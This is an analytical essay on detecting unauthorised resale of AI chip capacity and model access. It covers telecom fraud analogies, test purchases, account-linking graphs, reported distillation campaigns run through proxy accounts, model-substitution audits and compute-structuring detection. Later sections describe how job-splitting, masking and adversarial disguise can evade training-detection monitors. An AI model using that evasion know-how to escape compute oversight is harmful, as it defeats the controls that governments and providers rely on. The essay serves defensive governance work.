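In *Analysis and detection of SIMbox fraud in mobility networks* (2014), Murynets, Zabarankin and colleagues used a large American operator's call records for 500 SIM boxes that its fraud department had investigated and about 93,000 legitimate accounts. They calculated 48 features from a week of calls, such as the number of SIM cards in a device, the share of international calls and the number of places the device called from. They trained three classifiers on two thirds of the accounts and tested a weighted combination on the rest. The combination missed 9% of the SIM boxes and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the legitimate accounts.

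Some innocent devices looked very similar. Operators and manufacturers test mobile networks with probes, which use many SIM cards and call many different numbers. Before searching the whole network, Murynets and colleagues removed known probes and corporate accounts, as well as every device with fewer than ten SIM cards. This left 0.02% of active accounts for the classifiers to examine.

Some of the telephone signs have a counterpart in rented compute, but others depend on how people use phones:

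| Telephone sign | Counterpart in compute | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Many SIM cards in one device | Many login keys on one account | Fairly good, though automated jobs also create keys |
| Far more outgoing than incoming calls | Balance of incoming and outgoing data | Poor, because it depends on the job |
| A device that never moves | None | None, because servers stay in place |
| Innocent probes that resemble SIM boxes | Software companies that resemble resellers | A warning about false alarms |
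| A test call that arrives from the wrong number | A test purchase that lands on a tenant's chip | Good |

Detectors also become less accurate as fraud changes. Kouam and colleagues put the average accuracy of published call-record methods at 94.5%, but newer SIM boxes can imitate human calling habits. In *Battle of Wits*, Kouam, Viana and Tchana (2024) simulated this behaviour using the functions of devices then on the market. When the data contained only 50 fraudulent SIM cards, existing detectors caught none of the most elaborate imitations. Resellers could presumably change their login patterns too, so a detector that worked on last year's cases may no longer work.

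Physical signs are harder to imitate. SIM boxes often keep a SIM card in one place and the radio that uses it in another, which slows the network's check of the card. In tests with 12 ordinary phones and seven SIM boxes, Kouam and colleagues found that the boxes' delays in this check were up to 23 times those of the phones. A reseller's gateway might also add delay between a buyer and a rented server, but so would a company VPN between an employee and the server.

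### Buying an hour from a suspected intermediary

An operator can also call its own network and see how the calls arrive. For *Over-The-Top Bypass*, Sahin and Francillon made 15,872 test calls over eight months to phones belonging to an operator in a small European country. They compared the caller's real number with the one shown on the receiving phone, since a wrong number often meant the call had passed through an illegitimate gateway. They expected this check to miss some diversions but give no false alarms. They also checked whether calls arrived through a chat app instead of the telephone network, and 40% of the first 1,016 did.

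A provider can apply the same idea to chips with a test purchase:

1. The provider picks a seller whose listings resemble its own inventory and rents a machine for an hour as an ordinary customer.
2. It records the exact start and end times and reads the chip's identifier. It also connects from the rented machine to a server of its own, which shows the machine's public network address.
3. It runs a harmless job with a distinctive rhythm, such as four minutes at full load, one minute idle and two more at full load.
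4. It looks up the identifier and address in its allocation log to find which tenant held that chip at the time. It then checks whether the chip's power readings show the same rhythm.
5. It repeats the purchase on other days, in case the log was wrong or the seller has several suppliers.

To be useful in a test purchase, the allocation log has to show who held a particular chip at a particular time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers use allocation logs, billing records and usage figures to calculate how much computing each customer received, and report the totals to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year. Those totals would not show who held a particular chip when the test purchase was made.

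If the identifier, address and load pattern all lead to the same account, the provider can be confident that capacity it rented to that tenant has reached an outside buyer. The tenant may be the seller or may have supplied the seller through another reseller. Its login may also have been stolen, or it may have permission to resell, so the provider should check the contract before making an accusation. The provider learns nothing from the purchase about the seller's other customers. Sahin and Francillon could similarly show that someone had diverted a call but struggled to establish which carrier was responsible, because calls crossed several networks and the routes could change quickly.

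Failure to find a match does not clear the seller, because each provider's records cover only its own machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the main weakness of such data. If a fifth of the seller's capacity comes from the provider and the seller assigns chips at random, one purchase has a 20% chance of running on the provider's chips, and ten purchases have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of doing so at least once. Ten purchases of one chip-hour each would cost about $50 at the $5 price that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023. For comparison, commercial test calls cost $1 to $10 each when Sahin and Francillon wrote.

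The reported identifier is the weakest part of the evidence, because the seller may be able to falsify it. A false identifier might match nothing, or it might match a chip that the provider has rented to someone else, and the provider could then accuse an innocent tenant. A signed identity from attestation largely removes this risk, because the seller can't produce a valid signature for a chip it can't access. The signature proves that the chip answered the request, but not necessarily that it ran the buyer's job, so the load pattern is still worth checking.

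### How often a flag would be right

A provider can make test purchases only from sellers it can find. To look for private resale, it has to search its tenants' accounts. Because most tenants are not resellers, even a fairly accurate detector will produce more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 tenants resell capacity without disclosing it. If the provider's detector catches 90% of these resellers and wrongly flags 5% of the other tenants, it flags 90 resellers and 495 others. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

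A second sign can raise the share of flags that are correct. Suppose it has the same error rates, and the provider investigates only tenants that show both signs. If the errors are independent, 81 resellers (90% of 90) and about 25 other tenants (5% of 495) remain, so 77% of the flags are correct. The provider now misses 19 resellers instead of 10.

Independence between the two signs is a strong assumption, because one innocent cause can produce both. For example, a software company with users in many countries will have connections from many addresses and activity at all hours. If 40% of the tenants falsely flagged by the first sign also show the second, 198 of them remain flagged and only 29% of the flags are right.

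The thesis on household devices measured how much a second sign helped in practice. Combining its two models removed 75% of the false positives at an average cost of 7% of the true positives. The same reductions would leave this provider with 84 resellers and 124 other tenants:

| What the provider acts on | Resellers flagged | Other tenants flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 90 | 495 | 15% |
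| Two signs with independent errors | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Two signs that share 40% of false alarms | 81 | 198 | 29% |
| Two signs with the reductions from *Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference* | 84 | 124 | 40% |

The provider can also start with a group in which resale is more common. If 500 of its tenants rent whole servers and 50 of them are resellers, the original detector would flag 45 resellers and about 22 others, so two thirds of its flags would be right. The provider would not examine the 50 resellers outside the group. Murynets and colleagues had good reason to narrow their search this way, because even a 0.01% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a network of 100 million devices.

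A provider needs confirmed cases to learn its detector's real error rates. Test purchases from resellers could supply some, as test calls do for telephone operators. But resellers that advertise publicly may behave differently from those that sell privately, and a detector trained on the public ones might miss the private ones. Kouam and colleagues similarly warn that the fraud uncovered by test calls may no longer be representative of the rest.

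### Software companies with customers of their own

A company that sells a translation tool may have thousands of users in dozens of countries, and its servers may be busy day and night. Its users only send text to a web address, while a few employees log in to manage the machines. A detector that relies solely on the number of source addresses would flag this company.

A provider can remove many false alarms by counting administrators' logins separately from ordinary web connections. The provider can often tell the two apart in flow records because a remote login usually uses a different port (a number that directs traffic to a particular program) and lasts longer than a web request. A single company's servers also tend to run copies of the same software, and their load rises and falls together. A reseller's buyers, by contrast, log in separately and choose their own software.

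Some products are harder to classify, such as online notebook services that let customers write and run their own programs on a GPU, or film-rendering services that accept customers' plug-ins. These businesses can produce nearly every sign of resale, and the provider's contract may or may not treat them as resellers. The provider can ask the tenant what it sells and then sign up as a customer to check. A tenant that gives customers only a box for translating text is selling software, while one that gives them a login with full control of a machine is selling capacity, even if its website describes the product differently.

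Once the provider has checked a software company, it can exempt that company from further alerts, as Murynets and colleagues did with network probes. The provider should occasionally recheck, because a company with spare chips may begin to rent them out alongside its product. A sudden increase in administrators' keys would be a reason to ask the company whether it has done so.

### The privacy cost of metadata

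Even if the provider never reads the contents, connection records may show where a tenant's employees live, when they work and which other companies they deal with. A software company's users may not know that the provider exists. In the invented example, a provider that investigated every tenant its first detector flagged would examine the records of 495 tenants that had done nothing wrong.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes an automated system for monitoring hosted models that keeps particular logs for inspection only when a highly precise test indicates a specific kind of misuse. A resale detector whose flags are right 15% of the time would not be precise enough, though a combination of independent signs might come closer.

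More intrusive methods can be more accurate. *Boxed Out* detected 87% of real SIM-box calls from 30 seconds of audio, with no false positives, by recognising sound defects caused by internet transmission. But an operator that used this method everywhere would have to analyse all its customers' local calls, which Kouam and colleagues criticise as invasive and impractical. A chip provider that inspected its tenants' programs and data would face the same objections, and many of its contracts would forbid it.

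Providers can reduce the intrusion by collecting less data. Bellovin recorded only the first 16 bytes of each packet header, which excluded the destination address, so he learned how fast each machine sent data but not where the data went. A provider could store the number of new login keys each week instead of a permanent history of who used them. It could also start with public advertisements and test purchases, then turn to connection records if these give it reason to suspect a particular tenant. In a test purchase, the provider examines only the session it has paid for.

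## Detecting resold access to hosted AI models

A company that hosts a model receives every prompt and produces every answer, so it can see much more of its users' work than a company that rents out chips. But it has more trouble telling whose work it is. A chip reseller usually puts many users behind one account, while a reseller of model access, or proxy service, can spread its users over thousands of accounts. Some of these accounts may be with the model's developer and others with cloud companies that also sell access to the model. Several unrelated people may then share an account, and a single person's requests may be split among hundreds of accounts.

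The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes Poison Claude, a service that resold access to Claude, a family of models made by the US company Anthropic. Researchers at the security company Okta had investigated the service. Customers paid in cryptocurrency, received an access key and changed a setting so that their software sent its requests to Poison Claude, which forwarded each request through an account from its pool and returned the answer. The service charged 5–15% of the official price and openly said that it used free credits, such as a $100 bonus for accounts on Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. A misconfigured status page showed 881 users.

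Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found a reseller's package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about 0.13 yuan per dollar of credit. The ten cheapest services he tracked had median discounts of 94% to 98%. A seller charging so little can't be paying the official rate for what it claims to deliver. It may be using free credits or stolen keys, or sending its customers' requests to a cheaper model.

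### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using proxy services to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Developers often use this kind of training, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models. But Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three companies had broken its terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

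| Company accused | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

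Anthropic says that proxy services spread this traffic across its API (the interface programs use to send requests to a model) and other companies' clouds. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If a large group of accounts changes its behaviour together, one party is probably directing them, although the change alone doesn't identify that party. Metadata that matches a named employee is more specific evidence. Shared internet addresses are weaker evidence because several companies can use the same proxy.

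These are Anthropic's own claims. The company says industry partners saw some of the same activity on their systems, but its post includes no logs or account records that an outsider could check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls.

Other developers have made similar reports. Google said earlier that month that it had disrupted attempts to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models through more than 100,000 prompts, according to The Hacker News. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six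 companies, including the three Anthropic had originally named. The agencies' report may not independently confirm Anthropic's claims, because Anthropic shares its technical evidence with the authorities.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the agencies' advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry's response mainly defends distillation, but a proxy can resell access without permission whatever its customers do with the answers.

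Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In a June letter to US senators, it attributed to Alibaba 28.8 million exchanges made through about 25,000 accounts between April and June, according to The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. The periods overlap, so some of the increase may come from accounts that Anthropic had not yet linked to Alibaba in June.

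### Why limits on single accounts are weak

February's 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic did not say how long the accounts were active, but over a month that would be about 22 exchanges a day, which a programmer using an AI coding tool could easily exceed.

This average hides large differences between campaigns. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so even if it had 999, each averaged about 3,400. The September disclosure has enough detail to calculate some daily rates:

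| Activity | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |

A limit of 1,000 exchanges a day would not have restricted the average account in any of these cases. A limit of ten would have slowed Xiaomi but not Moonshot, and would have made Claude nearly useless for programming. A proxy can also get around a lower limit by opening more accounts. With a limit of 100 a day, Alibaba's peak traffic would have required about 30,000 accounts, and one proxy network was already running 20,000.

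Some resellers can be detected from the activity of a single account. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for subscriptions used out of proportion to their price. The agencies say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, so these accounts might be busy at all hours. An ordinary customer who leaves an automated program running would look similar.

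### Linking accounts into a network

A provider can instead look for accounts that one party controls. It links two accounts if they share something unusual, such as a payment card, a server or a long, distinctive prompt. Accounts connected through a chain of links form a group, even if those at opposite ends have nothing in common.

Suppose a provider with 100,000 accounts investigates seven of them:

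| Accounts | What they share | Accounts that share it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A payment card | 2 |
| B, C and D | A rented server that sends their requests | 3 |
| D and E | A 400-word prompt that appears nowhere else | 2 |
| E and F | A VPN address | 2,000 |
| F and G | A payment card | 2 |

The provider should ignore the VPN link, or count it only when other evidence supports it, because a randomly chosen account has about a 2% chance of using the same VPN address as E, compared with a 0.001% chance of having the same card as A. Counting every shared attribute would put all seven accounts in one group with the other 1,998 users of the VPN. Without the VPN link, A, B, C, D and E form one group, and F and G form another. F and G might belong to two colleagues sharing a company card.

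The provider can then check timing. If accounts A to E always start and stop sending requests within seconds of one another, a single program is probably distributing work among them. The evidence is stronger if they also replace one another when the provider bans an account. Timing is less useful on its own, because thousands of unrelated companies run automated jobs at midnight.

Long chains are less reliable than short ones. A connects to E through three links (the card, the server and the prompt). If each link has a 95% chance of reflecting common control and the errors are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.95³, or about 86%. For ten links, it is about 60%. A provider that bans everyone in a large group is therefore likely to ban some people who don't belong in it, and should require more evidence for accounts at the edges of the group.

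Matching prompts can also be misleading, because many coding tools attach the same standard instructions to every user's requests. The provider has to remove these known texts before looking for matches. Matches in the remaining text can be strong evidence that accounts are connected. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that more than 3,500 accounts in the Alibaba case used one fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, which allowed Anthropic to attribute them to a single effort.

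Grouping accounts by shared payment cards and servers may identify only the proxy. Anthropic says that Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and that some accounts in the second also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To tell the proxy's customers apart, the provider has to compare the requests. Repeated prompts aimed at one capability may come from one customer, while questions about tax returns and holiday plans probably come from others.

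When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to the second. A provider might do better to map as much of the network as possible before banning any accounts, although the proxy can keep selling access in the meantime. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them individually.

Such a graph reveals little about some intermediaries. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect customers' exchanges with the models for training. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought saved exchanges from data vendors. It didn't need an account to get them, so linking accounts would not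 have revealed it as the buyer.

A developer can link only the accounts it can see. If a proxy buys Claude through a cloud company, the cloud company usually has the payment and login records. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend comparing activity across developers, cloud companies and aggregators (services that offer many companies' models through one interface). They also warn that some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users.

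### Sending a marked request through a proxy

A model provider can adapt the test purchase described for chips. It buys access from a suspected proxy, sends a harmless prompt containing a random phrase, and searches its own logs for that phrase. The account that submitted the phrase is part of the proxy's pool of accounts. This is simpler than matching chip identifiers or power readings, because the provider receives the prompt itself.

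Each test exposes one account, so the provider has to repeat it. If a pool has 1,000 accounts and the proxy chooses one at random for each request, 1,000 tests would expose about 632 accounts (1,000 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰)), and 3,000 tests would expose about 950. The provider could start its graph from the first few accounts and find many of the others through shared cards and servers. As with chips, a match does not prove that the account's owner agreed to the resale.

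If the phrase doesn't appear in the logs, the proxy may have used an account with a cloud company, or it may have sent the request to a different model from the one its customers paid for.

### Testing which model the customer receives

A buyer who pays a proxy for an expensive model sees only the returned text, and a cheaper model can often produce a plausible answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how an outsider could detect such a substitution. It considers sellers that use a less precise version of the advertised model, send only some requests to a substitute, or recognise test questions and answer those with the advertised model.

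Some published research uses "shadow APIs", which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define in *Real Money, Fake Models* as unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, bypass regional restrictions and do not disclose where they get that access. They examined 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used language-model APIs, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. By searching for other code that used the same web addresses, they found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

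Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models on each of three services, or 24 endpoints, between September and December 2025. One of their methods, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and converts the answers into a list of numbers. The known model with the closest list is the best guess. They also used Model Equality Testing (MET), which compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from the official API. MET estimates how often a difference as large as the one measured would arise by chance if both samples came from the same model. If the probability is below 5%, the service fails.

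To estimate the error rates, the researchers built six endpoints, three that ran the model they claimed to run and three that secretly used another. They sent 100 queries to each for LLMmap and a separate set of 600 requests for MET.

| Result | LLMmap | MET |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the controlled endpoints | 96% | 88.3% |
| False alarms on honest endpoints | 3% | 4.7% |
| Substitutions missed | 5% | 18.7% |
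| Failures on the three live services | 11 of 24 endpoints | 40 of 66 comparisons |

These failures are far too common to be chance. With a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints should fail LLMmap, and about three of 66 honest comparisons should fail MET. But three honest endpoints are a small sample for estimating an error rate, and a live service may use settings that the controlled test did not include. One service failed 19 of its 22 MET comparisons, while another failed only seven.

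A failed test can mean that the buyer received a better model. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to save money would have little reason to make that swap unless it had a cheap supply of the better model.

Two services advertised GPT-5, but LLMmap matched their answers to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. This result is hard to accept because the services scored only 2.2 to 7.8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform like the advertised model on standard tests, but a small model would probably do much worse on this one. It seems more likely that LLMmap misidentified the model, or that the services used GPT-5 for at least some requests.

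A service can also provide the correct model but give worse answers, which is easier to miss. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, yet the model's accuracy on a set of medical questions fell from 83.8% through Google's API to about 37% through each of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had limited how much the model could reason before answering. A buyer therefore needs to test answer quality as well as model identity. Price did not predict quality in this study, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

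A legitimate change to a model's settings can also look like substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an 80-query audit that flagged a different model 78% of the time. It flagged a small change in temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, only 8% of the time, but it flagged changes in reasoning effort 61% of the time, even though the model was the same. The audit also estimated the share of substituted answers at 53% for a different model and 14% for changed reasoning effort. This estimate separates the two cases better than the flag does.

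Partial substitution is even harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least 24 LLMmap probes. If a proxy sends 10% of requests to a cheap model, two or three of 24 probes would reach that model on average, and there is an 8% chance (0.9²⁴) that none would. Even if a few did, the advertised model would probably remain the closest match. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by calculating how likely the advertised model would be to produce each returned text. The auditor needs a copy of the model, so the method works for openly released models but not for Claude or GPT-5.

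A buyer can run a few tests before paying for a large job and repeat them while it runs, since a proxy may change its supplier at any time. Passing these tests is weak evidence that the proxy is honest and no evidence that it keeps customers' data confidential, because it has to read each prompt to forward it. Okta warned that proxies could leak or sell this data, and Anthropic says some proxy operators save and sell their customers' exchanges.

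### Identity checks and their cost

Usage limits do little to stop a proxy that can open new accounts for free. An identity check makes each account more expensive. A proxy that obtains $100 of free credit and resells it at 5–15% of the official price earns $5 to $15 per account. If passing the check costs more than that in forged documents, payments to real people or staff time, opening accounts for the credit is no longer profitable. The provider would have to require the check before granting the credit, and the check would be less effective against a proxy whose customers will pay more for access, as a blocked AI company might.

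In February, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most often. By September it could also require users to verify their identity if it saw signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it banned those who failed. Checking only these users affects fewer people than checking everyone, but someone travelling abroad or using a VPN may still have to provide identity documents because they share an IP address with a proxy, and a user without acceptable documents could lose an account they had paid for.

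Checks also don't remove the demand for resold access. Most researchers who used shadow APIs for their papers worked in places such as China, where access to some of the models is restricted, and Zhang and colleagues decline to treat this use alone as misconduct. They suggest lower academic prices, and collaborations in which a co-author in a supported country runs the official queries. These measures could reduce the number of ordinary customers whose traffic hides a distiller's, but they would not help people who want access for everyday work.

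The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. Proxy traffic adds to this problem because one account can carry requests from both a distiller and a student. The altered answers could also cause an honest service to fail a model-identity test. A request for identification at least tells users they are under suspicion and lets them respond.

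Anthropic also now shows a summary of Claude's internal reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training another model. This weakens one reason to use a proxy and doesn't require identifying anyone, but honest developers who want to study the full reasoning can no longer see it either.

Detecting resale intrudes on users' privacy, and identity checks don't avoid this problem. In September Anthropic described requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded to Claude, including surveillance footage and live passwords. The users thought they were using a Chinese company's model and had no agreement with Anthropic, but its investigators learned a great deal about them. A provider could read fewer prompts if it first linked accounts by payment and timing, though it may still need to read some to tell a proxy's customers apart.

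Authorised resellers are the most likely to suffer from an automatic ban. A legitimate aggregator sends many unrelated people's requests from the same servers and pays for all of them, so it looks much like a proxy on a graph. The provider can exempt it by contract and require it to label each request with a stable customer number but no name. If one customer sends thousands of variations of a prompt, the provider can ask the aggregator about that customer and leave the others alone. The aggregator would have to keep each customer's number the same, because a distiller that received a new one every day would look like many small customers.

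## Linking one workload split across accounts and providers

An end user can buy several small allotments of computing capacity, perhaps through different intermediaries, and use them all for one large job. Each chip provider then sees an unremarkable small customer. To detect the large job, someone has to discover that several accounts serve the same user.

Egan and Heim call this "structuring". The term compute structuring also covers altering a workload so that it escapes a rule. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method for detecting it. They distinguish three types:

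- **Sequential workloads.** The customer trains a model in stages and passes the partly trained model from one job to the next.
- **Disaggregated workloads.** Several jobs train copies of the model at the same time, each on different data, and periodically combine what they have learned.
- **Masking.** The customer makes training look like something else, such as a weather simulation or the running of a finished model.

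Seferis and Fist argue from scenarios and did not test the method on a provider's records, so nobody knows how often it would miss a split job or flag an innocent customer.

### Five assumptions

The method depends on five assumptions about providers and their customers:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run the training of a frontier model.
2. Providers can record the hardware, duration, network traffic and chip use of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
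3. Providers check their customers' identities and so know who runs which job.
4. Providers can report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body, using customer numbers instead of names.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. If structuring without being caught takes three years or more, Seferis and Fist consider the method successful, because other models will have overtaken the result.

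The assumption about records is the best supported, since providers already collect much of this data. The assumption about identity is the weakest where capacity is resold, because the customer the provider checked may not be the end user. Resale also makes it harder to limit the scheme to ten companies, because the chips may belong to smaller firms such as the one that installed the Brisbane cluster.

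### Deciding whether a job could be training

Seferis and Fist's first algorithm classifies a single job:

1. The provider looks up the customer and asks what the job is.
2. If the customer says it is training, the provider labels it "training" and stops.
3. Otherwise, the provider calculates the job's theoretical operations (the number of chips times their peak speed times the duration), its operations per second, and the bandwidth between its machines.
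4. If all three figures reach their thresholds, the provider labels the job "training".
5. If only one or two do, it labels the job "potentially training".
6. If none does, it labels the job "non-training".

The thresholds have letters, and the algorithm for adding up several jobs uses a fourth:

| Threshold | What it measures | How Seferis and Fist would set it |
|---|---|---|
| C | Total operations | At the legal threshold for a group of jobs; about 1% of it for a single job |
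| R | Operations per second | So low that training a frontier model would take three to four years |
| B | Bandwidth between machines | Near the speed of the best connections between GPUs |
| D | Data exchanged between jobs | The model's size times the expected number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude |

If the legal threshold is 10²⁶ operations, C for a single job would be 10²⁴ operations. R could be 10¹⁸ operations per second, a rate at which 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.2 years.

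A job of 10²⁴ operations would occupy 1,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. The job would just reach both C and R. The provider labels it "training" if fast connections join the machines and "potentially training" if they don't. Stopping after three days would reduce the total to 2.6 × 10²³ operations but leave the rate unchanged, so the job would still be "potentially training".

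Seferis and Fist claim that masking can't defeat this test because a customer who adds fake traffic to a training job still uses the operations, rate and bandwidth that training needs. This is convincing for total operations but less so for bandwidth, since newer training methods need much less communication between machines. The algorithm partly allows for this by labelling a job "potentially training" if it reaches any one threshold.

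### Adding up a customer's jobs

The second algorithm looks for jobs that might belong together:

1. The provider takes one customer's identity and list of jobs, and finds the earliest start and the latest end.
2. For every time interval between those two points, it collects the jobs that might be training.
3. It takes every subset of these jobs that run one after another and adds up their operations and durations. If the total reaches C, or the total divided by the combined duration reaches R, it marks the customer "to-be-inspected".
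4. It takes every subset of jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than D, and applies the same two tests to their combined operations.
5. It puts the sequential and parallel jobs together and tests them again.
6. If the customer passes every test, the provider treats it as benign.

Suppose a customer runs five jobs in a row, each of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Each job is below the 10²⁶ threshold, but the running total passes it during the fourth job and reaches 1.5 × 10²⁶ by the end of the fifth. On 10,000 chips of the same speed as before, each job would take about 35 days and the whole series 174 days.

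The provider could mark the customer for inspection at the first job, without waiting for the fourth, because ten thousand chips perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, ten times R. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate as well as the total for this reason, since splitting a job into stages doesn't change how fast the customer is working. The rate test is nearly sufficient for sequential jobs. A customer who stays below R needs more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, and by then Seferis and Fist no longer consider the model a concern.

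The sum matters more for parallel jobs, because their rates add. Four jobs that each perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second are all below R, but together they perform 1.6 × 10¹⁸. The provider combines them only if they exchange more than D, so for these jobs the method depends heavily on measuring traffic.

Seferis and Fist define the list of jobs as those that are running or that the customer has submitted to run later. A customer who orders each stage after the previous one ends would never have two stages on the list at once. To link the stages, the provider would also have to keep finished jobs on the list, perhaps for the 18 months in which a developer is likely to complete a model.

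Checking every subset is also impractical, since 20 jobs have about a million possible subsets and 50 have about 10¹⁵. A provider can get the same answers without searching them all, though Seferis and Fist do not discuss this. For sequential jobs, it needs only the largest total number of operations that non-overlapping jobs can produce. It can sort the jobs by end time and, for each one, keep the larger of two figures: the best total without that job, or the job's own operations plus the best total from jobs that ended before it began. For parallel jobs, it can link any two that exchange more than D and add up the operations in each connected group. A computer could do both for thousands of jobs in seconds.

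### How many customers the thresholds would flag

Since one job at or above R is enough, the method flags every customer who runs a job on 1,000 or more such chips, including a company serving a popular chatbot or a laboratory simulating the climate. Seferis and Fist reply that missing a dangerous training run is worse than an unnecessary inspection, and that there are few providers and few companies that can pay for frontier training.

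However, the count should include every company that can afford the job of 10²⁴ operations, not only those that can afford frontier training. The job uses about 278,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, and many companies can pay that. A better defence is that providers already negotiate individually with customers who want this many chips, so an inspection could begin with people and documents the provider knows.

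Seferis and Fist took the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists two laws that still use a threshold based on total training operations. California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10²⁵.

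Each of the five jobs in the example would exceed the European threshold by itself, so splitting the work into those stages would not avoid it. But a provider that applied Seferis and Fist's reasoning to that threshold of 10²⁵ would have to lower R to 10¹⁷, or 100 chips, and would flag many more ordinary customers. Both laws also place their duties on the model's developer. Neither creates the exchange of records between cloud providers that the method assumes, and the American proposal for reporting training by foreign customers never took effect.

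### Telling training from inference

A provider could reduce the false alarms by measuring what the chips are doing, mainly to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Heim and colleagues describe classifiers that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. They caution that researchers ran most of those jobs under fairly uniform conditions, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

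In a 2026 test for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 kinds of workload on nine Nvidia GPU models and recorded nine measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy, finding 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. Its accuracy on undisguised workloads was at least 99.4% even when they tested it on a GPU model left out of its training data.

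Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier usually detected training despite new disguises, particularly when a job used several chips, because training leaves a pattern in the traffic between them. It did worst when the person disguising the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier, detecting between 43% and 87% of those runs.

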